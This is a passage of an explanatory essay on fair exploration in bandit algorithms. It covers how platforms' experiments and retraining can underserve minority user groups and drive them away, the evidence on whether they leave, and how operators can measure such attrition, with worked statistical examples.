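# Fair exploration on online platforms and the loss of underserved minority groups

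## How platforms learn by trying things on their users

Online platforms learn much of what to show, recommend or offer by trying options on some users, recording what those users do, and adjusting. Fair exploration is the study of who is made worse off by these trials and who benefits. The worry is about minority groups, meaning groups that supply a small share of a platform's users or data, whether or not the law protects them. Such a group is underserved if it receives worse service than other groups do, or than the platform could provide. If its members leave, the platform loses the data it needs to serve them better.

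Video thumbnails are a simple example. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers choose the still image for billions of short videos on an unnamed platform. When an uploader supplies no cover image, the software cuts the video into segments and keeps the best-scoring frame from each, which leaves fewer than ten candidates. Each time the video appears on someone's homepage, the system shows one candidate and logs whether the viewer watches or skips. Over many viewers, it shifts towards the frame that draws the most engagement from the global audience as a whole.

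Suppose one viewer in ten reads a different language from the rest, and the winning frame is full of on-screen text. Those viewers get the wrong image every time, but they barely affect the average used to choose it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that viewers' tastes differ and list personalised thumbnails as future work.

### The bandit model and regret

Researchers model this kind of repeated choice as a *multi-armed bandit*, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which an algorithm has $K$ options, or arms, and $T$ rounds. In each round it picks one option and receives a random reward, whose distribution depends only on the option. It sees only the reward of the option it picked. For example, a news site that showed a reader headline A never finds out whether that reader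 would have clicked on headline B.

This is why the site has to experiment. *Exploitation* means choosing the option that looks best on the data so far, and *exploration* means choosing another option to learn how good it is. Exploration probably gives the current user something worse, and the benefit goes to later users.

*Regret* measures the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. Write $\mu(a)$ for the average reward of option $a$, $\mu^*$ for the highest of these averages, and $a_t$ for the option chosen in round $t$. Then

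$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

If two items have click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, showing the weaker one loses 0.1 expected clicks each time, or 10 over 100 showings. A platform can only estimate its regret, because the formula uses the true click rates, which the platform doesn't know. But it can compare policies in a live test. When Han and colleagues showed candidate frames at random, the rate of "satisfied" clicks, a measure that reflects longer watching and reactions such as likes, fell 0.86% below the rate for the old fixed thumbnail. Their bandit raised it by 1.72%.

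### Three common rules

A *greedy policy* always exploits, so bad luck can lock it onto the wrong option. Suppose it starts by showing each of the two items once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better item is skipped and the weaker one is clicked. The better item's average is then zero, and the weaker item's average can never fall back to zero, so the policy never shows the better item again. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) points out that greedy policies still do well in many applications, since a sufficiently varied stream of users can supply the information that deliberate exploration would have provided.

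*Epsilon-greedy* exploits most of the time but picks an option at random in a fixed share of rounds, $\varepsilon$. With two items and $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the weaker item gets 5% of all showings even after the evidence against it is overwhelming. At the click rates above, the platform loses an expected 5 clicks per 1,000 showings, indefinitely. Operators can shrink $\varepsilon$ over time, but the schedule still doesn't depend on the results of the trials.

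An *upper confidence bound* rule steers exploration toward uncertain options by scoring each option as its average so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, then picking the highest score. In the version that Slivkins presents, the bonus is $\sqrt{2\log T / n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the option has been chosen. With $T$ = 10,000, an item with an average of 0.6 over 1,000 showings scores about 0.74, while an item with an average of 0.5 over only 100 showings scores about 0.93, so the rule shows the second item. An item's bonus shrinks as it is shown more, and the rule moves on from the item once its score is no longer the highest. Adaptive rules of this kind can keep regret to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, whereas epsilon-greedy with a well-chosen shrinking $\varepsilon$ has a guarantee of roughly $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, these are on the order of 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, ignoring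 constants and logarithms.

The thumbnail system uses Thompson sampling, a related rule that draws a random plausible click rate for each frame and shows the frame with the highest draw. Click data reach the servers late, so Han and colleagues reasoned that an upper confidence bound rule would show every viewer the same frame until new data arrived.

### When users differ

All of this looks for one best option, and where users differ there may not be one. A *contextual bandit* first observes features of the user, such as location, language or device, and learns a policy that maps features to options. Consider the two items again, with invented click rates for a minority group that makes up a tenth of the visits:

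| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, 90% of visits | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Minority, 10% of visits | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All visits | 0.57 | 0.51 |

A bandit without features settles on item A, and its regret against the best single item then stops growing. Yet it still loses 0.3 expected clicks on each minority visit, or 30 clicks per 1,000 visits overall, for as long as the system runs. If the policy can take the group into account, the natural benchmark becomes the best item for each user, and the same loss counts as regret. A report of low regret therefore means little unless the reader knows which features the benchmark used. Even with features, a policy that learns about the minority separately has only a tenth of the visits to learn from.

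*Group regret* is the part of the regret that falls on the members of one group. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, define it for a group $g$ as

$$R_T^g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}(g_t = g)\,\bigl(\mu(A_t^*) - \mu(A_t)\bigr)\right],$$

where $g_t$ is the group of the user who arrives in round $t$, $A_t$ is the option the algorithm picks, and $A_t^*$ is the best option available for that user. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(g_t = g)$ equals one when the user belongs to the group and zero otherwise. Raghavan and colleagues work with the same quantity under the name "minority regret".

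Total regret is the sum of the groups' regrets, so the same total can be split between groups in very different ways. Suppose users lose 100 clicks, 50 of them over 9,500 majority visits and 50 over 500 minority visits. The two groups have equal group regret, but the minority loses nineteen times as much per visit. Comparing groups of different sizes therefore requires regret per visit or per person.

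Group regret also misses cases where every available option is poor for a user, because it only compares the chosen option with the best one available. For example, a voice assistant that incorrectly transcribes a request can pick the best available response to the incorrect transcript and incur no regret.

### Users and providers

Platforms recommend options to users. These options include providers, such as drivers, sellers and creators, who need the algorithm to pick them in order to earn. Users and providers can have different complaints about fairness.

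Much of the work on fair bandits concerns the provider side. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) treats the options as people, such as loan applicants from different populations, and defines fairness as never favouring a worse applicant over a better one. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) aims to give each group of options enough exposure while selecting on merit within the group. Baek and Farias explain that such results do not carry over directly to users, because a provider wants the algorithm to choose it whatever the reward, whereas a user and the platform both want a good choice. On the user side, *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) found comparatively little research on the burdens that exploration places on the people it affects.

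Fairness to providers can conflict with fairness to users. A music service that promises new artists a tenth of all plays is trying those artists out on its listeners, some of whom will like what they hear less. A platform could fully meet its guarantee to providers while leaving a minority of its users worse off.

### Fair in the end, unfair on the way

A *fairness guarantee* is a bound, stated in advance, on how badly any group is served. It may apply throughout learning or only in the long run, and Joseph and colleagues proved that the gap between the two can be large in their provider setting. The best policy satisfies their definition of fairness automatically, since it never favours a worse option. During learning, though, an ordinary bandit rule favours some options before the data can rank them, and sometimes these are the wrong ones. To stay fair in every round, their algorithm gives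 equal chances to all options whose confidence intervals overlap with the leader's, directly or through a chain of overlaps, until the data separate them. With $k$ options, a fair algorithm needs on the order of $k^3$ rounds before its regret guarantee becomes useful, compared with $k$ for an unconstrained one. For ten options that means 1,000 rounds instead of 10, up to constants, and they showed that no fair algorithm can do substantially better.

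How long users wait for a platform to learn what suits them depends on the size of their group. Suppose a platform needs 800 visits from a group to find out which item suits it, and receives 1,000 visits a day, 50 of them from a minority. If it learns about each group separately, it finds the right item for the majority within the first day and for the minority after sixteen days. Everyone gets the right item from then on, so the delay has little effect on an average taken over a year, even though minority users who left in the second week never benefited.

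In practice the learning may never end, because the options keep changing. In *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee, Nam and colleagues at Amazon Alexa AI (2022) describe a voice assistant that tries alternatives on customers to learn which of its apps, or "skills", should answer a request. They tested it in an experiment with about 6 million customers and deployed a new model each week for four weeks. Average satisfaction was higher than with the existing system, although the fourth model did worse than the third. They warn that a new model can improve the average while routing rarer kinds of request less well, so they limit how far each model may depart from existing behaviour on each kind of request.

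Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, refined those limits by setting them according to the topic of the request. In one of their test settings, a new model had to match the current one on at least 99% of shopping requests, but only 90 to 97% of music requests. They count any change from the current model as exploration, which is broader than the usual meaning. A group of users who ask about the same topics in a different way has no limit of its own, though the same mechanism could presumably set limits for groups if the operator knew who belonged to them.

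When a system learns by trying things on people, they are in effect subjects of an experiment. In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), an early statement of the ethical concern, Bird, Barocas and colleagues argued that systems that experiment on users autonomously pose risks of their own, that companies were already trying out such systems on a massive scale, and that the questions become urgent where large populations depend on the service, as in transport and healthcare. Their slides apply three principles from research on human subjects: respect for persons, beneficence, and justice, which they describe as a "fair distribution of risk". The comparison with medicine is apt because the original application of bandit algorithms was the design of ethical medical trials, as Slivkins notes. But unlike patients in a trial, who normally give consent, people scrolling through a feed rarely know that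 they are part of an experiment.

### Worse service, felt unfairness and departure

A group can receive worse service, believe that it does, or leave, and any of these can happen without the others. Studies of speech recognition offer evidence on all three. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial systems by word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. The mean was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for Caucasian American speakers. The gap varied by product: 26% against 16% for Google's system, 9% against 7% for Amazon's, and 21% for both groups with IBM's. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) still describes equitable access for speakers of African American English as an unmet promise.

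*Perceived unfairness* is a user's belief that the platform treats them or their group worse than it should. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects at four sites in the United States. Of these, 53.5% reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion when using voice technology, and 49.8% said they stop using it when it fails them. Sites with more reported exclusion did not always have more people who stop. In Atlanta, 44.2% reported exclusion and 47.7% said they stop, while on the Gulf Coast 52.5% reported exclusion and 36.1% said they stop. Some participants blamed their own speech for the errors, so users may not complain about a platform even when it serves them worse. Others adapted, including one who described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. A platform that measures success by completed requests would probably count that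 person as well served.

These answers are weak evidence that people leave. The survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, and all its participants reported using voice technology regularly, so "stop using" may often mean abandoning a task or a device for a while. Departure is measured by the *retention rate*, the share of current users who are still present in the next period, or by *attrition*, which is one minus that rate. Even a clear fall in a group's retention does not show why people left, since they also leave because they move, find a cheaper rival or no longer need the service.

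## Measuring whether underserved groups leave

The worry that platforms drive minority users away rests on three claims: that poor service makes people leave, that feeling unfairly treated makes people leave, and that minority groups leave at higher rates because they are underserved. The evidence for the first is fairly good, although much of it measures how much people use a service rather than whether they quit. There is little evidence for the second. Evidence on the third from two large platforms conflicts, so operators have to measure attrition themselves.

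### Poor service

*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) compared Uber riders whose trips arrived very late with statistically similar riders who took the same kind of trip and arrived on time. The late riders later spent 5–10% less on Uber. Three of the four authors worked at Uber at the time, and the comparison is available on request but not printed in the paper. Matching also can't rule out differences between riders that Uber didn't record.

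The fall in spending doesn't show how many late riders left. They may all have stayed and taken fewer trips. If the whole fall came from riders who quit, then 5–10% of late riders did, assuming the quitters had been average spenders.

Facebook ran an experiment in which it removed, for a random group of users, some of the terms in its ranking formula that favoured better posts. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from people who run experiments at technology companies, reports that the biggest impact came from removing the terms aimed at clickbait and "adsfarm" content. It also cites an earlier industry white paper, which found that signals of quality tend to go with lower predicted engagement but can raise long-term retention. A platform that ranks posts by predicted clicks may therefore lose users slowly while its click rates stay high.

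Quality clearly affects how much people use a platform, and it probably affects whether they stay. But these effects are averages over all users. A minority group might be more sensitive to poor service, or less sensitive if its members have no other platform to use.

### Feeling unfairly treated

Most of the evidence on perceived unfairness comes from what people say, as in Liang and Wassink's survey of dialect speakers. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, asked Bangladeshi university students to judge scenarios involving ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. Students could call a scenario unfair without giving up whatever the service still provides, as they would have to if they left it.

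Even if people who feel unfairly treated leave more often, the feeling may not be the cause. Rasel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people's judgements of fairness depended more on whether the outcome favoured them than on how the researchers explained it. People who get worse service may both consider the platform unfair and leave, and they might have left just as often without thinking about fairness.

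To separate the two, an experiment has to hold the service constant, change what users believe about it, and measure what they do. Uber's experiment with apologies comes close, because an apology sent after a trip can change what the rider thinks of Uber but not the trip itself. Halperin and colleagues followed 1.5 million riders whose trips were among the most delayed 5% in their city, which usually meant arriving at least 10–15 minutes after the original estimate. An hour after the trip, Uber sent each rider an apology, a $5 coupon, both or neither.

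The apologies and coupons made very little difference. Within a week, 67.4% of riders who got nothing had taken another trip, compared with 67.2% of those who got only an apology and 68.0% of those who got only a coupon. Riders whose apology included a promise to do better took about 1% fewer trips over the next 84 days, an effect at the edge of statistical significance. After a third late trip, another apology with a coupon reduced later spending. Halperin and colleagues think that apologies raise expectations, which the next late trip disappoints. So beliefs can affect use, but these beliefs were about reliability. A rider who thinks Uber is unreliable doesn't necessarily think it treats some people worse than others.

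Some users who object to an algorithm try to change it instead of leaving, so a platform could have many such users and lose few of them. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people see. Activists have used this tactic to promote posts they believe an algorithm suppresses.

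### Black users of Facebook

In February 2021, an internal Facebook report found that the number of Black monthly users had fallen 2.7% in one month, to 17.3 million adults. That is a loss of about 480,000. The report also said that use by Black people had peaked in September 2020. The Washington Post published the figures after seeing them in documents that lawyers for the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave to Congress.

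There is good reason to think Facebook was underserving these users. In 2019 its researchers found that 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful targeted Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people. Yet according to an internal document from April 2020, roughly 90% of hate speech takedowns concerned statements against white people and men. In another internal study, around 2018, researchers had warned that Black users were "in danger" of leaving because of how Facebook applied its hate speech policy.

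None of this shows why the number fell. The count of monthly users depends on both how many people join and how many leave. If 5% of users leave and 5% join in an ordinary month, a 2.7% fall could mean that 7.7% left, or that only 2.3% joined. The Post's article also gives no comparable figure for other users. If their numbers fell just as much, the cause probably had nothing to do with race.

The September peak is also a poor starting point, because use always falls after a peak. People may have been using Facebook more than usual in September 2020, during the pandemic and shortly before a presidential election, and some of that extra use would have faded whatever the company did. Facebook's own research found that TikTok appealed especially to younger Black users. They may have preferred TikTok anyway, or disliked Facebook for years and only then found an alternative.

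In December 2019, Facebook researchers proposed overhauling the company's automatic removal system to target the hate speech that users rated as worst. If Facebook had launched the new system for a random half of its users, it could have measured whether Black users in that half were more likely to stay than those in the other half. Executives rejected the main part of the proposal in February 2020.

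### Minority drivers on BlaBlaCar

Evidence from ride-sharing points the other way. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (Lambin and Palikot, 2026) studies BlaBlaCar in France, where people driving between cities sell their spare seats. Passengers see each driver's name, photo and reviews before they book. The researchers classified drivers as minority if their names were of Arabic or African origin, or if facial recognition software identified them as such. These drivers posted 14% of the listings.

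Among drivers with five reviews or fewer, minority drivers earned 11.6% less per listing than similar majority drivers. The gap was 3.3% among drivers with more than 15 reviews. If worse treatment makes people leave, new minority drivers should be the most likely to leave.

In December 2018 the researchers went back to the profiles of drivers they had seen earlier. They counted a driver as gone if the driver had received no new reviews since the last sighting. They then estimated the odds of exit with a logistic regression, in which a negative coefficient means lower odds:

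| | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Minority driver | −0.129 | 0.028 |
| New driver | 1.350 | 0.024 |
| Minority and new (extra effect) | 0.079 | 0.065 |

The first row means that established minority drivers had about 12% lower odds of leaving than other established drivers. The last row shows how much this difference changes among new drivers. The difference between new minority drivers and other new drivers is therefore the sum of the first and last rows, −0.129 + 0.079 = −0.05, or about 5% lower odds of leaving for minority drivers. If the estimates for new and established drivers are roughly independent, this sum has a standard error of about 0.06, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% lower to 7% higher odds. The data show no sign that new minority drivers leave more often, and they make a large difference unlikely.

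When exit is measured by reviews, a driver who keeps offering seats but sells none appears to have left. Minority drivers sell fewer seats, so this error should exaggerate their exit rather than hide it. Lambin and Palikot also got similar results when they counted listings instead of reviews.

A more serious problem is that the regression compares drivers who post equally often. If discrimination leads minority drivers to post less before they quit, this adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. The study also leaves out people who expected discrimination and never signed up. BlaBlaCar drivers are providers, whose disadvantage comes from passengers' choices, so the result may not apply to people who receive poor recommendations.

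### Why people stay

BlaBlaCar drivers have reasons to put up with a bad start. Most are making the trip anyway, so an empty seat costs them little, and their position improves with each review. Lambin and Palikot estimate that passengers expect a new minority driver to deliver a ride worth 3.06 out of 5, while these drivers receive an average of 4.92. Because their first few reviews correct such a large mistake, minority drivers have more to gain from attracting early passengers than other new drivers do. They respond to unfair treatment by investing more in the platform, setting their first prices an estimated 7.2% below the level that would maximise immediate profit, compared with 4.7% for other new drivers.

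Other people stay because they have few alternatives. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in India, in areas such as ride-sharing, delivery and home services. The workers neither understood nor trusted the systems that allocate jobs and set pay, and they complained of penalties for things outside their control, such as traffic. Yet many had taken the work because they lacked other options. Kumar and Narayanan propose letting workers carry their reputation from one platform to another, which would make leaving easier. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are, and they provide little evidence about workers who had quit, because everyone interviewed was still doing the work.

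A low attrition rate is therefore weak evidence of good service. The rate may also rise suddenly, because people with nowhere else to go can leave as soon as a rival appears. Operators have reason to track how much people use the service as well as whether they quit. Lambin and Palikot did this by also counting drivers as disaffected if they had gained fewer than five new reviews, and got much the same result as for exit.

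### Retention curves by group

The simplest way to look for a problem is to draw retention curves. The operator takes everyone who joined in the same month and plots the share still active after one week, one month, three months and so on, with a separate line for each group.

Tracking users from the month they join matters because new users leave much more often than established ones. On BlaBlaCar, new drivers had nearly four times the odds of leaving. Suppose that in both groups, 30% of newcomers and 5% of established users leave each month. If newcomers make up half of the minority but only a tenth of the majority, monthly attrition will be 17.5% for the minority and 7.5% for the majority, even though users at the same stage leave at the same rate.

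The operator also has to decide when an inactive user has left, and a single cut-off can create a false gap between groups. Someone who opens an app at random times, once a month on average, has a 37% chance of going 30 days without opening it. For someone who opens it four times a month, the chance is about 2%. If a minority group uses the service less often, a 30-day rule will count many of its members as lost while they are still using the app. The operator can set a longer cut-off for infrequent users, based on their past habits, and check how many "lost" users later return.

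When there is a gap between the groups, adjusting for things settled before people joined, such as country or the advertisement that brought them in, makes the comparison fairer. But the damage can be hidden by adjusting for how much people have used the service since joining, as with the BlaBlaCar regression.

Many platforms don't know who belongs to which group and have to guess from names, language or location. Wrong guesses shrink the measured gap. Suppose minority members leave at a rate of 12% and everyone else at 10%, but only 70% of the people the platform labels as minority members belong to the minority. The labeled group will leave at a rate of 11.4%, so a gap of 2 percentage points looks like 1.4. Detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many users.

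### Correcting for survivors

The users who remain on a platform tend to be those it serves well. This *survivor bias* can make the platform's treatment of a minority appear to improve when it hasn't changed.

Suppose 1,000 members of a minority group join a platform. It serves 500 of them well, and they rate it 4.5 out of 5. It serves the other 500 badly, and they rate it 2.5. Each month, 5% of the well-served members and 20% of the badly served members leave.

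| | At the start | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Well-served members | 500 | 368 |
| Badly served members | 500 | 131 |
| Average rating | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Monthly attrition | 12.5% | 8.9% |

Half the group has left and nobody's service has improved, yet the average rating has risen by half a point and attrition has fallen by more than a quarter. An operator who surveys only current users would conclude that the problem is shrinking without any intervention.

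An operator can correct for departures by measuring quality early, before many people have left, and by continuing to report results for everyone who joined. It can also give more weight to remaining members who resemble those who left. In the example, 73.5% of well-served members and 26.2% of badly served members remain after six months. Weighting each remaining member by the inverse of their chance of remaining gives well-served members a weight of 1.36 and badly served members a weight of 3.81, which restores the original average of 3.5. Weighting only works if the operator recorded how well the platform served people before they left, and if some badly served members remain to represent those who left.

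Survivor bias could also have produced the pattern on BlaBlaCar. If the least successful minority drivers quit, the remaining ones would look better, and the earnings gap would close without any change in how passengers treat them. To check for this, Lambin and Palikot sorted listings into tenths by the driver's number of reviews. Minority drivers made up 16.4% of the lowest tenth, 13.0% of the sixth and 14.9% of the highest. The researchers consider these differences modest and note that the share doesn't fall steadily.

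I would put little weight on this check because the fall from 16.4% to 13.0% has several possible explanations. Minority drivers could be about a quarter less likely than others to reach the sixth tenth, they could gain reviews more slowly, or more of them could have joined recently. The exit regression is better evidence because it follows individual drivers.

### Asking people why they left

Exit surveys can help explain a gap in retention if the operator contacts a random sample of lapsed users soon after they leave, by email or phone because they no longer open the app. The operator should ask the same questions of users who stayed. If 40% of leavers and 38% of stayers complain about irrelevant recommendations, the complaint is weak evidence of why people left.

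Answers will still be incomplete. The angriest and the most indifferent users who left may ignore the survey. Others may not know that the platform served them worse than other people, or may blame themselves, as some of Liang and Wassink's participants did.

Operators can also learn from public complaints, which are easy to collect. *Unveiling Inclusiveness-Related User Feedback in Mobile Applications* (Arony, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,000 posts from Reddit, X and the Google Play Store about 50 popular apps, looking for users who felt excluded because of a group they belonged to. In one post, a Discord user said they couldn't chat with friends because the app didn't support their cochlear implant. The study found that a language model could identify such posts, so a company could monitor them continuously. Complaints can alert an operator to problems that nobody thought to measure,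 but they don't show how many people left, and they miss anyone who left without complaining.

### Changing quality at random

The most convincing way to find out whether poor service makes users leave is to change the quality of service for a random set of users and compare how many stay. Deliberately making service worse for a minority would be hard to defend, but an operator with an improvement ready, such as better speech recognition for a dialect, can launch it for a random half of the group first. If fewer people leave in that half, poor service was causing some of the departures.

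*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes such a test, run on the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit from 10 November to 8 December 2025. The test compared recommendations designed to keep users on the platform with ones designed to produce the most matches. The analysis estimated the effect on each user's odds of leaving, using 14 characteristics recorded before the test to make the estimate more precise. It also tracked whether companies left, to check whether the platform was keeping job seekers at employers' expense.

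Even with random assignment, both sets of job seekers deal with the same companies, so better recommendations for one set can change what the other set receives. The comparison then no longer shows what would happen if everyone got the new system.

When a recommender learns from users, a temporary change can have effects that outlast it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment with a temporary content moderation campaign. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from it, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Similarly, a month of different recommendations for a minority group could affect its members long after the test, so the operator should keep tracking them.

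An outside event can sometimes serve as a natural experiment. French railway workers went on strike for two days in every five between April and June 2018, and BlaBlaCar drivers who happened to travel on strike days sold about 50% more seats and collected reviews faster. Minority drivers made up 14.7% of active drivers on strike days and 14.8% on other days, which suggests that they weren't choosing their dates to profit from the strike. After the strike ended, new minority drivers who had driven on a strike day earned €2.86 more per trip than those who hadn't. The same difference among new non-minority drivers was €1.78. Lambin and Palikot used the strike to study earnings, but a platform operator could use a similar event to study departures.

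### Tests run soon after a launch

Companies usually test a new algorithm with an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random set of users and the old version to the rest. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows how even a perfectly randomised test can lead a company to adopt a change that eventually makes the platform lose users. The argument is theoretical and uses no platform data.

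In Ma's model, the same number of new users arrive in every period. In the version that Ma simulates, half of them belong to a well-served segment, which receives recommendations of quality 0.75, and half to a poorly served segment, which receives quality 0.25. A user leaves at the end of a period with probability

$$(1-q)(1-e),$$

where $q$ is the quality of the recommendations and $e$ represents personal reasons for staying that the platform can't observe. Half of each segment has $e$ = 0.75 and the other half has $e$ = 0.25. Because poorly served users leave sooner, they make up half of all newcomers but only a quarter of the users present at any time.

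Now the platform introduces an algorithm that raises quality for the poorly served segment from 0.25 to about 0.44 and lowers it for the well-served segment from 0.75 to about 0.70. Ma's formulas give the following results, with the number of users expressed as a multiple of one period's arrivals:

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, during the test | New algorithm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
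| Attrition per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Well-served users | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.49 |
| Poorly served users | 1.78 | 1.78 | 2.37 |
| All users | 7.11 | 7.11 | 6.86 |

The test shows higher quality and lower attrition, but the platform ends up with 3.5% fewer users. The poorly served segment turns over quickly, so the benefit there appears almost at once. Members of the well-served segment stay for a long time, so the full effect of a slightly higher risk of leaving takes many periods to appear. In Ma's simulation, the total number of users rises at first and stays above its old level until the seventh period.

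The bias here favours a change that helps the underserved. An operator might still want to make that change, since the number of poorly served users grows by a third, but a short test would understate its drawbacks.

In this model the operator can avoid the mistake by looking at each segment separately. With steady arrivals, the long-run number of users in a segment is inversely proportional to their risk of leaving. During the test, attrition in the poorly served segment falls by a quarter, from 28.1% to 21.1%, so that segment will eventually grow by a third. In the well-served segment it rises from 9.4% to 11.1%, so that segment will shrink by 16%. Adding the two projected sizes gives the correct long-run total. The calculation is exact only because a change in quality multiplies every user's risk within a segment by the same factor. Real users may not behave this way, but reporting results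 by segment would still show that the two are moving in opposite directions.

Another problem with real tests is that people take time to react. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, a change in how a social media platform ranks content takes around a month to reach half of its long-term effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its long-term level exponentially, a two-week test would capture only about 29% of it. A monthly subscriber who becomes dissatisfied on the third day may not cancel until the thirtieth. To account for these delays, operators can keep a random set of users on the old version for several months, although Ma doubts that even 150 days is always enough.

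### How many users a test needs

Small groups make all of this harder, because differences in attrition are usually small and it takes many people to detect them. To compare attrition rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each arm of a test needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. To tell 10% attrition from 11%, the formula gives

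$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0900 + 0.0979)}{0.01^2} \approx 14{,}750.$$

That is the number of *group members* in each arm. If the group makes up 5% of users and the platform assigns everyone at random, each arm needs about 295,000 users, or 590,000 in total. A test large enough for the whole platform can be twenty times too small for the minority.

Ending the test early makes a difference even harder to detect. If only 29% of a one-point difference has appeared after two weeks, the operator would need roughly 170,000 group members in each arm to detect it then.

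If the operator knows which users belong to the group, it can run the test on them alone, which takes about 29,500 people instead of 590,000. But the group may not be that large. With 10,000 members split evenly between two arms, the test can reliably tell 10% attrition from about 11.7%, but it can't reliably detect a much smaller difference. Running the test for longer helps if the effect is still growing. Adjusting for characteristics recorded before the test, as the Wantedly test did, also helps. The operator can also measure how often people use the service, which may change sooner than the departure rate.

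Results for a very small group should include a margin of error. Suppose each arm has 500 members and 10% of them leave. The measured difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.7 to +3.7 percentage points, so the worse version of the service could still be causing over a third more people to leave than the better one.

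## How departures make the service worse for those who remain

When members of a minority group leave, the platform trains its next model on less of their data. That model probably serves the group worse and may drive more of its members away. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls this loop *disparity amplification* and gives a mathematical model of it that can be solved by hand in small cases.

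### The retention equation

In each period, every group suffers some average *loss*, a number that measures how badly the platform's predictions fit its members. Write $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ for the number of users from group $k$ in period $t$, $\mathcal{R}_k^{(t)}$ for the group's loss, and $b_k$ for the number of new users who arrive each period. Then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\bigl(\mathcal{R}_k^{(t)}\bigr) + b_k,$$

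where $\nu$ is the retention rate, which falls as the loss rises. The platform then trains a new model on whoever is present. It does this in the ordinary way, by minimising the average loss over all users, so a group's influence on the model is proportional to its size.

If retention stays constant, the group's size settles where departures equal arrivals. Setting $\lambda = \lambda\nu + b$ gives

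$$\lambda^* = \frac{b}{1-\nu}.$$

Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 new users per period, with retention rates of 0.9 and 0.8. They settle at 10,000 and 5,000 users. The second group is half the size because its attrition rate is twice as high. On a service that people rarely leave, a much smaller gap in retention has the same effect. For example, rates of 0.98 and 0.96 give 50,000 and 25,000 users.

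But retention doesn't stay constant. The second group now supplies a third of the data instead of half, so the next model fits that group less well, and the group's retention falls below 0.8. The decline might stop after a small further drop, or it might continue until the platform serves only the first group.

This account assumes that worse service lowers retention by the same amount in every group. The minority drivers on BlaBlaCar earned less but didn't leave more often, so the loop may not occur in a group with strong reasons to stay.

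### Why equal treatment can be unstable

A *fixed point* is a set of group sizes that stays the same from one period to the next. It is stable if the sizes return to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows. Hashimoto and colleagues show that a platform can start at a perfectly fair fixed point and still drift away from it.

In the simplest example, the platform picks a single number $\theta$ for everyone. One group wants $-1$ and the other wants 1. The loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and what the user wants, and the retention rate is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. If the groups are the same size, the best choice is $\theta = 0$, which gives both groups a loss of 1 and a retention rate of 37%. If 1,000 new users join each group per period, both groups settle at 1,582 users.

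Suppose that by chance the group at 1 has 16 users too many and the other group has 16 too few. The average moves to about 0.01, which is slightly better for the larger group. In the next period the platform keeps $1/e$ of the surplus users, or about 37%. The larger group's better retention adds another $2/e$ of the original imbalance. The imbalance is therefore multiplied by $3/e$, or about 1.10, each period and doubles roughly every seven periods.

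The general condition covers $k$ groups of equal size with equal losses. The fixed point is unstable if

$$\rho_{\max}\bigl(\nabla L\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L^\top\bigr) > \frac{k\,(1-\nu)}{-\nu'}.$$

The left side measures how strongly a change in the mix of users changes the groups' losses. Here $\nabla L$ lists the slope of each group's loss with respect to the model's parameters, $H$ is the curvature of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. On the right, $\nu'$ is the slope of the retention rate.

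In the example the slopes are 2 and $-2$ and the curvature is 2, so the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

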